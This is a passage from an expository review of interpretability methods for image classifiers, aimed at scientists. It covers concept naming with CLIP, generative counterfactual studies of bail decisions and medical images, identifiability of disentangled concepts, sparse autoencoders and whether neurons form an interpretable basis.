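Language models also generate concepts that no photograph could show. For the skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch", as well as concepts absent from the data, such as "medical report". The label-free lists include surroundings by design, because one of the prompts is for things commonly seen around the class.

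Filters remove some of these. In a study by Gong and colleagues, 39 volunteers rated explanations on whether the concepts were visible, described the image and were causally connected to the class. The full method scored higher than lists that a language model had written without seeing the images, and higher than the same method without the rating step. Passing the filters of Oikarinen and colleagues is weaker evidence of quality, because they use CLIP's own scores to decide which phrases CLIP can detect. A phrase can pass because CLIP responds to the things that usually surround what it names. Filtering can also remove too much. A language model instructed to discard background concepts would discard the fishermen's fingers, which an auditor of a fish classifier most needs to see.

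Describing images in specialist vocabulary requires models trained in that field. Gong and colleagues say that general multimodal models may struggle to describe skin tumours in the proper terms, and *ConceptScope* (2025) finds that machine-written captions convey general traits but miss specific concepts. MONET and CXR-CLIP address this by training on medical images. A biologist who studies fin injuries may have no such model, and perhaps too few captioned photographs to train one.

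A more direct remedy for context errors is to tie the score to the right part of the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues split the CLIP score into contributions from each patch of the image and each attention head, a component of the encoder that gathers information from the patches. They give more weight to heads whose maps overlap with outlines of the concept, and discard the rest as context. The AUC for telling whether a part was visible rose from 0.50 to 0.60 on the ImageNet images and from 0.49 to 0.53 on the birds. Bottlenecks built on the new scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. A detector with an AUC of 0.53 is still of little use to a scientist, and the method needs outlined examples to set the weights.

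Object detectors ground the concepts from the start, but the original VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the classes that the language model linked it to. A concept marked only in images of puffins is nearly a label for "puffin", and De Santis and colleagues found that, with this restriction, random words worked about as well as real concepts. Searching every image for every concept avoids this problem, but for ImageNet it would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

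*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts with CLIP similarity scores and adjusts them until they reconstruct the activations of the classifier under study. The final maps depend mainly on that classifier, so they are useful to an auditor who wants to know what the classifier responds to.

### When no word fits

The naming rule in *Discover-then-Name* returns the closest word even if no word is close. Rao and colleagues found two directions that were both named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added phrases for the two types to the vocabulary, each direction got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the directions were named "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. A reader who saw only those names might conclude that the network recognises cities.

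A biologist can add terms from her field guide to the vocabulary, and leave a direction unnamed if even the closest phrase is far from it. But if a pattern in the fins is new to science, the closest phrase will describe something else, and she will have to look at the images herself.

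## The case for studying the whole model and letting people name what changes

It is easier to see what a model responds to in images prepared for that purpose. Suppose the biologist has a model that predicts from a photograph whether a dolphin will survive the next year. A program could alter a photograph, keeping it realistic, until the prediction changes, then show her both versions. She describes the difference in her own words and checks whether the property she named also predicts survival in photographs of real animals. Nobody has to list concepts in advance or find directions inside the network. The method relies only on how the prediction depends on the image, so it can work even if, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, only the model as a whole represents something in the world.

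*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends this kind of interpretation from outside by comparing models with human experts. Experts often judge well but explain themselves badly, and studies have found that what they attend to differs from the reasons they report. We trust them because of their record. By the same standard, Oh argues, an approximate interpretation of a model can support a scientific claim if we state its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. But a good record is evidence for an expert's judgements, not for the reasons the expert invents afterwards, so support for an interpretation must come mostly from the tests.

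### Moving an image towards a higher prediction

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, turn the idea into a procedure that other researchers can repeat:

1. Train a predictor, m, that estimates the outcome from an image.
2. Train a generator, G, that turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic image.
3. Start from a random z and change it in small steps so that the prediction m(G(z)) rises.
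4. Show people the first and last images side by side, let them guess which has the higher prediction, and tell them the answer each time.
5. Ask them what differs between the images, and group their answers.
6. Have other people rate real photographs for the property that the first group named, and compare the ratings with the predictions and the outcomes.

In its simplest form, each move in step 3 is

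z ← z + η ∇_z m(G(z))

where the gradient ∇_z gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest and η is a small step size.

The ring of four pixels shows why the generator matters. The formula (x1 + x3)(x2 + x4) predicts adjacency perfectly for the six images that occur. If only pixels 1 and 3 are bright, it gives 0, and the quickest way to raise it is to brighten pixels 2 and 4. With all four pixels on, it gives 4, although Y never exceeds 1 and no such image occurs. A generator that produces only images with two bright pixels would have to move one of the bright pixels instead, for example from 3 to 2. After seeing a few such before-and-after pairs, most people would notice that the bright pixels end up side by side.

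Likewise, when Ludwig and Mullainathan changed pixels directly to raise a face's predicted age, the result no longer looked like a face. Their generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Changing z instead of the pixels produced a believable older face. An attribution map for age was no substitute, because it highlighted almost the whole face and could not show how any part would have to change.

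Pairs of real photographs would avoid the need for a generator, but two real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the prediction, and people comparing them would name many of these irrelevant differences.

### Booking photographs and judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan applied the procedure to judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a person under arrest waits for trial in jail or at home. After exclusions, they had 51,751 arrests with booking photographs. They trained the predictor on 22,696 of them and report results for another 9,604, of which judges detained 23.3%. (They set the rest aside until the journal had accepted the article, and the main findings were similar there.)

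The predictor reached an AUC of 0.625 from the photograph alone, and adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised it to 0.780. Judges detained people in the top quarter of its photograph-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than people in the bottom quarter. The difference in detention rates between people facing violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 points. The model predicts what judges do, so these results are not evidence that you can tell from a face who will commit a crime.

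Much of what the predictor had learned was not on any existing list. Sex, age, race, skin tone, four traits from the psychology of faces (such as trustworthiness) and ordinary people's guesses about the judge together explained only 22% of the variation in its predictions.

To test the procedure on a property with a known name, Ludwig and Mullainathan first altered faces to change their predicted age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The researchers then altered faces to change the predicted risk of detention. At first, the 54 participants did little better than guessing, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. With pairs of real photographs, people were right only 51.4% of the time. Nearly 40% of the participants said the difference was that one person looked better groomed.

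For the second round, the pairs of images had to differ in something other than grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new predictor on matched pairs of people, one detained and one released, whom people had rated as equally well groomed, so grooming could no longer help it. (They also matched on skin tone, which is related to grooming.) The alternative was to hold grooming constant at each step with a program that predicts it, but that program's mistakes would add up over hundreds of steps. Participants who saw the new images named a second property, a wide or full face.

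| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the altered pairs | 54 | 52 |
| How often they named it | Nearly 40% of people | About 22% of comments |
| Share of variation in the model's predictions | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Change in predicted detention rate | −1.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Change in actual detention rate | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |

The last two rows show the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each property, as other people rated it in real photographs. Judges more often released people who looked well groomed or heavy-faced. The result for heavy faces is more robust, because it hardly changed when Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for all the other properties, while the association with grooming fell by about half.

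The new names cover only a small part of what the predictor learned. Adding both to the known properties raised the share of explained variation in its predictions from 22% to 27%. Some of the remainder is probably noise, but further rounds might find more names. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't know how many rounds are possible before matching on all the earlier properties becomes too hard.

They also asked 15 people who worked at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what influences judges. None mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After looking at real photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about the judges' decisions were about as accurate as the model's, but combining the two predicted the decisions considerably better than either alone, so the experts and the model seem to have used different information.

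### Medical images and a panel of experts

Interpreting medical images takes expertise, whereas almost anyone can have an opinion about judges' habits. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, showed altered images to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers. The study covered eight prediction tasks across three kinds of image: retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

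Their generator, StylEx, learns from the classifier as well as from the images. It encodes a real image and rebuilds it while minimising

L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

The first term penalises images that look unreal, the second penalises differences from the original, and the third penalises any change in the classifier's output. The third term makes the generator keep small details that affect the prediction, which an ordinary generator might drop.

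StylEx controls the image through 5,952 numbers. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number in 1,000 images, and kept those that often changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction. This left about ten for each classifier. The panel then saw one change at a time, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants had seen everything that raised the prediction change at once.

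Some changes matched textbook signs. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and wider retinal veins raised the predicted probability of smoking. Others reflected how the data came about. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of the patient being a woman. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex.

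A pale ring around the cornea usually comes with age, and so does high blood sugar, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of it. The panel's explanation was that the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic patients that refers the sickest elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. An engineer who didn't know this could easily have reported the ring as a sign of good health.

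A few of the changes may be new to medicine. One classifier predicted a higher probability of high blood sugar when the eyelid margins were paler, perhaps because diabetes affects the oil glands there. But this classifier was the weakest of the eight, with an AUC of 0.70, below the minimum of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues had intended. They compared the panel's ideas with the medical literature but left tests on new data to later studies. Their evidence for the new signs is therefore weaker than Ludwig and Mullainathan's evidence for grooming and heavy faces, which other people had rated on thousands of real photographs.

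### Teaching people new words

Ludwig and Mullainathan accept one limit of their procedure. Because people have to name the discovery, it can't produce a wholly new concept that nobody yet understands, as gravity once was. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people should learn new words for such concepts. (This is the same Been Kim who argued for starting with the concepts that doctors already use.)

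Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, it made a move that surprised top players. If a general pattern lay behind the move, people still have no word for it. A word would let them refer to the pattern briefly and combine it with other words, as "house" gives us "houseboat". Naming a model's concepts would also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, to remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

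Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but object that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Given that concession, they have a good argument that new words would help, but not that we can't understand AI without them, as their title claims. They also disagree that the gap will close as models grow, and expect it to widen once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do.

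Their own experiments use language models. They add new words to a model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model, and using those words in a prompt controls the length or variety of its answers. The researchers use these words to teach the model human concepts. They also train a word for the model's own standard of a good answer, which is closer to what a scientist needs, but this word also concerns text.

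The best evidence Hewitt and colleagues cite that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. Hewitt and colleagues think a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already knows, and champions are the people whose play is closest to AlphaZero's. The study leaves open whether less exceptional learners could learn such concepts.

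### Can people learn a machine's categories?

In an earlier experiment, *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested more than 25,000 ordinary people. They took two networks, SeLa and MoCo, trained on unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, and used each to divide the photographs into 3,000 groups. Some participants saw ten photographs from one group and chose which of two new ones belonged with them. Others saw a short written description instead of the ten photographs.

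The results depend on a group's purity, which is 1 if all its photographs have the same ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%.

| Network and purity | Examples, wrong answer from any other group | Examples, wrong answer from the most similar group | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
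| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 62.5 | 96.5 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 |

People learned groups of medium purity almost as well as ordinary ImageNet classes, for which they scored 99%. These groups don't correspond to any one label, so the networks had found categories that people can recognise but ImageNet doesn't list. People could usually describe these groups too. For the most mixed SeLa groups, a description worked better than examples, because a phrase such as "low quality photo" makes explicit a shared feature that is hard to infer from ten blurred pictures.

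Scores fell sharply when the wrong answer came from the most similar group. Laina and colleagues suggest that the programs had split natural categories too finely, with three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels. People had learned roughly what each group contained but not where its boundaries were. A biologist who wants to tell two kinds of notch apart needs to know those boundaries. More practice might help, as it did for Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants, who practised on 50 pairs with feedback.

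### When several things change at once

When an image of a face is altered to raise the predicted risk, the face may change in several ways, and people may name the wrong one. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this danger to the Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in ink blots. They therefore had paid participants, rather than themselves, interpret the images. Three research assistants who did not know the results then sorted the participants' comments into categories. When one assistant put a comment in a category, another agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 5% if they had sorted at random.

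Agreement doesn't show that the name is right, since many people can make the same mistake. Ratings of real photographs are a better check, but they can't separate properties that tend to occur together. The words that participants used most often included "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy", so the predictor may respond to facial hair more than to grooming in general. Suppose a predictor responds only to beards, giving a risk of 30% with a beard and 20% without. If 30% of well-groomed men and 70% of scruffy men have beards, the average predicted risk is 23% for well-groomed men and 27% for scruffy men, so grooming would pass the test even though the predictor ignores it.

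The obvious remedy is to have people rate beards as well, and compare well-groomed and scruffy men separately among those with beards and those without. Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked participants to play the judge, showing them criminal records with faces that a program had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were more likely to detain people whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. The alterations therefore affected their decisions, but if the program also changed beards, "well-groomed" may still be the wrong name for what changed. Even the pairs of faces made to hold grooming constant sometimes differed slightly in grooming, and perhaps in age.

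Lang and colleagues reduce this problem by changing one number at a time, but the changes are still hard to name. Their experts could see some changes clearly but not describe them. Even for a change as simple as the brightness of an X-ray, Lang and colleagues call it under-exposure in the summary and over-exposure in the results. One expert for each kind of image chose which changes the panel would discuss, partly by whether they seemed physiologically plausible. This removes artefacts of the generator, but it could also remove a real sign that doctors can't yet explain.

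### What a new question costs

People can only name changes that the generator can draw. If it has never learned to produce notched fins, the altered photographs won't show notches, however much the predictor relies on them. Training StylEx with the classifier makes such omissions less likely. Lang and colleagues also warn that this type of generator works well on standardised images but struggles with varied backgrounds, poses and distances. Dolphins photographed from a moving boat are difficult for it, though cropping the pictures to the fin would help, and image generators have improved a great deal since both studies.

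Each new outcome also needs a new predictor and new participants. For grooming alone, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 192,280 ratings from 343 people. They needed so many partly because two people's ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14, which made a single rating unreliable. Lang and colleagues trained each generator for eight days on four specialised processors.

Some of this work can be reused for later questions. Ludwig and Mullainathan used one generator for both age and detention, because it had learned only from the photographs. Anyone can also use the ratings as labels to train a concept detector. A sparse autoencoder also needs people to interpret its directions, and most of its 32,000 may be irrelevant to the question, whereas the altered images show only what affects one prediction. For a biologist with a single question about survival, starting with altered images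 is probably less work. If she expects to ask dozens of questions about the same photographs, a sparse autoencoder becomes more attractive because she has to interpret its directions only once.

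## Does unlabelled data determine one set of concepts?

A biologist who interprets a dictionary of directions once and uses it for dozens of questions is assuming that it doesn't depend on the particular training run that produced it. Her concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions together allow only one set of concepts, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. If the concepts aren't identifiable, a colleague with the same photographs could find a different set that fits equally well.

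Suppose that the base length and height of dorsal fins vary independently in some population. Let z1 and z2 be the logarithms of the two measurements, shifted and scaled so that each follows a standard normal curve, and suppose that both needed the same scaling. Their joint density is

p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre, so rotating the axes changes nothing. A rotation by 45 degrees (with one axis flipped) gives

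u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

These are again two independent standard normal factors. The logarithms of length and height add up to the logarithm of the fin's area, apart from a constant, so u1 measures the fin's size and u2 its elongation. A program that draws fins from their size and elongation can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that draws them from length and height. We can't tell from any number of photographs which pair is the real one, and biologists may find both useful.

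The reference distribution of a β-VAE has this symmetry. If the model still learns one pair rather than another, something else must be the cause, such as the different precision that each factor needs.

### An impossibility theorem

Rotation makes the factors ambiguous only when they are normally distributed. If a spot is equally likely to be anywhere in a square, the horizontal and vertical axes are the only pair of straight axes along which its positions are independent. But neural networks can also learn curved axes, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that these make the factors ambiguous again, for any independent factors that have a probability density. With at least two such factors z, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though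 every new factor depends on every old one.

One such function for the spot stretches each coordinate so that it follows a normal curve, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and undoes the stretching. A spot at (0.9, 0.5) gets the new coordinates (0.82, 0.82). Moving it straight up to (0.9, 0.9) changes both new coordinates, to (0.97, 0.50). Yet the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread over the square, just like the old ones. Since f is invertible, a decoder can turn either pair into the same images. A method that separates z perfectly therefore mixes up the factors of an equally good explanation, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two explanations.

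The theorem covers arbitrary ways of producing images, so a method might still succeed on the images we actually have, where the curved coordinates of the spot would be strange to learn. Locatello and colleagues accept this, but insist that success then depends on assumptions that suit both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

### Twelve thousand trained models

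To test how well the usual assumptions work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths, seven sets of images with known factors, and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They then scored how well each model separated the true factors.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

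Quantities computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict the scores, so researchers could not use them to identify the lucky runs. When settings chosen with one score on one set of images were reused on the same images with a new seed, they did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on other images, and to 54.9% if the score changed too, which is little better than picking at random.

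The images were simple, mostly single objects or shapes, and the study is from 2018, so the percentages may not apply to current models. Choosing a run is still difficult, though. A biologist who trains ten β-VAEs on her fin images gets ten sets of latent variables, and she needs some labels or careful visual inspection to pick one.

### What extra information would settle it

Locatello and colleagues suggest going beyond purely unsupervised learning, for example by using images that come in groups or in sequence. Several kinds of information can help to choose between sets of concepts that fit the unlabelled data equally well.

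| Condition | What a scientist collects | Labelling involved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, at most one of them normal, that combine linearly and invertibly | Images, and activations in which the concepts add up | None |
| Factors that are independent once we know a side variable, which affects each of them differently | The season, place or age group of each photograph | One note per image, often recorded anyway |
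| Pairs of images that differ in only some factors | Repeated photographs of the same animal | Someone has to match the animals |
| Environments in which few of the causal rules change | Photographs from several places, and their locations | One note per image |
| Interventions that set one factor at a time, until every factor has had a turn | Images from one experiment per factor | A record of treatments, plus the experiments |

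The first condition comes from a classical result about independent component analysis, which *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* derives from a more general theorem. Under this condition, unlabelled data is enough to identify the concepts, because linearity rules out curved axes and the concepts' non-normal distributions rule out rotated ones. Pixels don't satisfy it, since moving a fin sideways doesn't add a fixed pattern to the image. The activations of a deep layer might satisfy it if there are no more concepts than units.

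A side variable can do the same job for normal factors. Suppose z1 and z2 both have variance 1 in one bay, while in another bay the length of the fins varies more and z1 has variance 4. Length and height are still independent in both bays, but size and elongation have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. A program given the bay of each photograph can therefore choose length and height. If both variances had quadrupled, both pairs would have stayed independent and the program could not have chosen between them. For curved mixing, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved in 2018 that 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of the side variable are enough to separate n factors, though the scale of each may be stretched. Ten factors would take 21 such values, which are easier to get from dates than from bays.

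When data comes in pairs, whether it determines one set of concepts depends on what changes within each pair. If each pair differs in a single factor, and each factor changes in some of the pairs, then only axes that match the factors make every pair differ along a single axis. Two photographs of a dolphin taken a second apart are less informative. The view changes but the animal's markings don't, so such pairs separate the animal from the view but not its notches from its colour.

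Factors that influence each other are harder to identify. Suppose scarring equals twice the age plus noise in one bay, and three times the age plus noise in another. A program might look for a set of variables in which only one rule changes between the bays. Age and scarring fit, but so do age and "scarring minus age", which equals age plus noise in the first bay and twice the age plus noise in the second. An experiment that set scarring without regard to age would rule out the second pair, because "scarring minus age" would still depend on age. Squires and others proved in 2023 that if both the mixing and the causal rules are linear, one such intervention on each factor, together with ordinary data, is enough to identify the factors. They also proved that different models can fit the data if any factor is left without an intervention. Researchers won't scar dolphins at random, but cell biologists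 can intervene much more easily, for example by applying a drug to one dish and not to another.

Choosing which data to record does part of what labelling does, because it influences which concepts the program finds. If the fins in the second bay had varied more in overall size, the same program would have chosen size and elongation. But nobody has to define a notch or mark where one appears, which removes the bias of a fixed vocabulary and most of the effort of labelling.

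### When sparsity is enough

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on a different assumption, that each activation is a sum of only a few directions. *A Unifying Framework* gives conditions under which these directions are identifiable up to order and scale. The activations must be linear in the concepts, with at most s concepts active at once, and the data must include every combination of s concepts at freely varying strengths. Any 2s directions must also be linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different sparse codes could produce the same activation.

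In the layer with two units and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), if only one concept is active at a time, all activations lie on three lines through the origin, and the directions are visible in a plot. If two can be active, the activations fill whole regions of the plane, and a point such as (1.2, 1.6) again has more than one possible code.

Ordinary SAEs don't impose this requirement on their directions, so they lack the guarantee, although researchers can check whether a finished dictionary meets the requirement. The guarantee also assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, but a real SAE is trained on a finite sample, and training may end at a solution that is not the best one.

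Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, under conditions much like those above. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must then sometimes use at least 2K directions, and every exact dictionary, whatever its size, must sometimes use at least K. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the invented one and another for "no pavement".

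### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the same layer of a language model with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their directions.

The DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 directions comes from an archetypal SAE, a type that Fel and others introduced for vision models in the same year. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, so it can't point to places where there are none, and two runs have less room to differ. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages so that reconstruction doesn't suffer. The dictionaries became much more stable, but a stable dictionary can still be wrong. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but they need not match any concept.

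Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, therefore tested whether SAEs recover directions known in advance. They generated a million artificial activations of 768 numbers, each the sum of about 60 random directions. Then they matched each learned direction to a true one. The table shows the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and the correlation between the learned and true amounts, for dictionaries in which every direction is equally common.

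| True directions | ReLU: directions | ReLU: amounts | TopK: directions | TopK: amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At the largest size, the TopK dictionary was hardly better than unrelated directions. Recovery also fell when some directions were much more common than others, as happens with concepts in real data.

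Choi and colleagues attribute much of the error to the encoder, which estimates the code in a single step. When they kept the smallest ReLU dictionary but searched for the best code for each activation separately, the correlation for the amounts rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For the largest dictionary it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because a better code doesn't help when the directions are wrong. Their own method does this search throughout training. It then recalculates the chosen amounts without the sparsity penalty, which removes the shrinkage that turned a true 2 into 1.8 in the earlier example. It also makes near-duplicate directions less likely to be active together. The method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

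On two vision and two language models, whose true concepts are unknown, the method raised the agreement between seeds by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for amounts, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE. In the artificial data, the methods whose runs agreed more also recovered more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90). This is some evidence that agreement is a sign of truth, but the artificial concepts occurred independently of each other and real ones don't. Two runs could agree on a direction for "wet and shiny" just because wetness and shininess often occur together in the data.

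### Neighbouring patches belong together

One such assumption is specific to images. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, but an SAE codes each patch separately, and shuffling the patches wouldn't change its training penalty. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to assuming that the codes of neighbouring patches are independent. The paper links this assumption to a common fault of vision SAEs, which represent adjacent parts of one region with different directions and leave holes in the middle of objects. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same picture. Archetypal SAEs keep the independence assumption, so making a dictionary stable doesn't remove this fault.

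Mencattini and colleagues' replacement splits the code of each patch into a smooth part that resembles the codes of neighbouring patches and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 artificial settings. They built those data to follow their own spatial model, so this result mainly shows that their assumption helps when the data fit it. The evidence from DINOv2 is more interesting, since the directions their method found there matched labelled concepts better and covered more complete regions with all four types of SAE they tried.

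The price was a worse reconstruction, mainly of fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues think that concepts don't live there. A notch in a fin does, and a biologist would have to check that the local part still picks it up. (Locatello is one of the paper's authors, and it follows the advice of 2018 by making a hidden assumption explicit and replacing it.)

### Features that split and return

The concepts in a dictionary also depend on its size. A larger dictionary can replace "fin" with "fin against open water" and "fin beside a boat". The sparsity penalty encourages this splitting for the same reason that it favours a direction for "wet and shiny". Because each dictionary yields a different set of concepts, there may seem to be no fact of the matter about what the concepts are.

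Peng and colleagues argue that the variation is what one should expect if atomic features exist. In their theory, a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms, and larger ones add rarer atoms to these. They tested this on two models that turn text into lists of numbers, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions:

- About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger SAE.
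- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components the figure was usually zero and never above 15%.
- Some general features that disappeared as the dictionary grew came back when it grew further.

The third result is the most surprising, and the hardest to reconcile with the view that features keep getting narrower indefinitely. But 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs did not persist, and common features might persist only because they account for much of the variation. The theory also requires a suitable level of sparsity, and image models may behave differently.

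In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether general and specific image features form a consistent hierarchy. If "notched fin" is a special case of "fin", then "fin" should be active whenever "notched fin" is, usually at least as strongly. Their score is the share of images with the specific feature that also have the general one. If "notched fin" is active in 200 photographs and "fin" in 150 of those, the score is 0.75. They also checked whether the two features' activations rise together, whether the specific feature is in fact more specific, and whether the special cases of one feature resemble each other.

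Current SAEs often have the features for a sensible hierarchy, but absorption damages it. In hard absorption, the general feature falls to zero when the specific one is active. In soft absorption, it only weakens as the specific one gets stronger. A biologist who selected photographs by a high score for "fin" would then miss the animals with the clearest notches, and any estimate of E[Y | C] for fins would mostly describe undamaged ones. Grandien and colleagues found the problem across methods designed to produce hierarchies, so she can't assume that a nested dictionary avoids it.

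### Do a network's own neurons supply the axes?

All these methods look for axes that the data leave undetermined, but a trained network may already fix some of them. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately, so rotating the activations before this step changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which the 45-degree rotation takes to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The network's units are therefore special directions in a way that the axes of a normal distribution are not.

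A special direction need not be meaningful. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Its example from vision was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Freiesleben and colleagues use the same example to argue against interpreting single units.

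In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The main evidence from vision is a retrained Inception v1. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and counts 99% to 100% of the new last layer's neurons as easily interpretable. In versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. This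 fits an older result from Bau and colleagues, who found that randomly rotating a layer removed 80% of the distinct concepts matching its units. But Cammarata both designed the new network and judged its neurons, and the original architecture still produced deep layers that were hard to interpret when he retrained it. A biologist with an ordinary network therefore can't assume that its neurons are interpretable. Even an interpretable neuron may not detect what she needs, as when she wants to count cats and the neuron detects V shapes.

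Most of the other evidence comes from language models. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function if one counts positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model and used AI agents to help describe its neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also found that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

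Other groups reached similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship project, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This is weaker than the claim that each neuron has one meaning. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" in texts about the Gospels and also in texts about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this neuron would see no connection between them.

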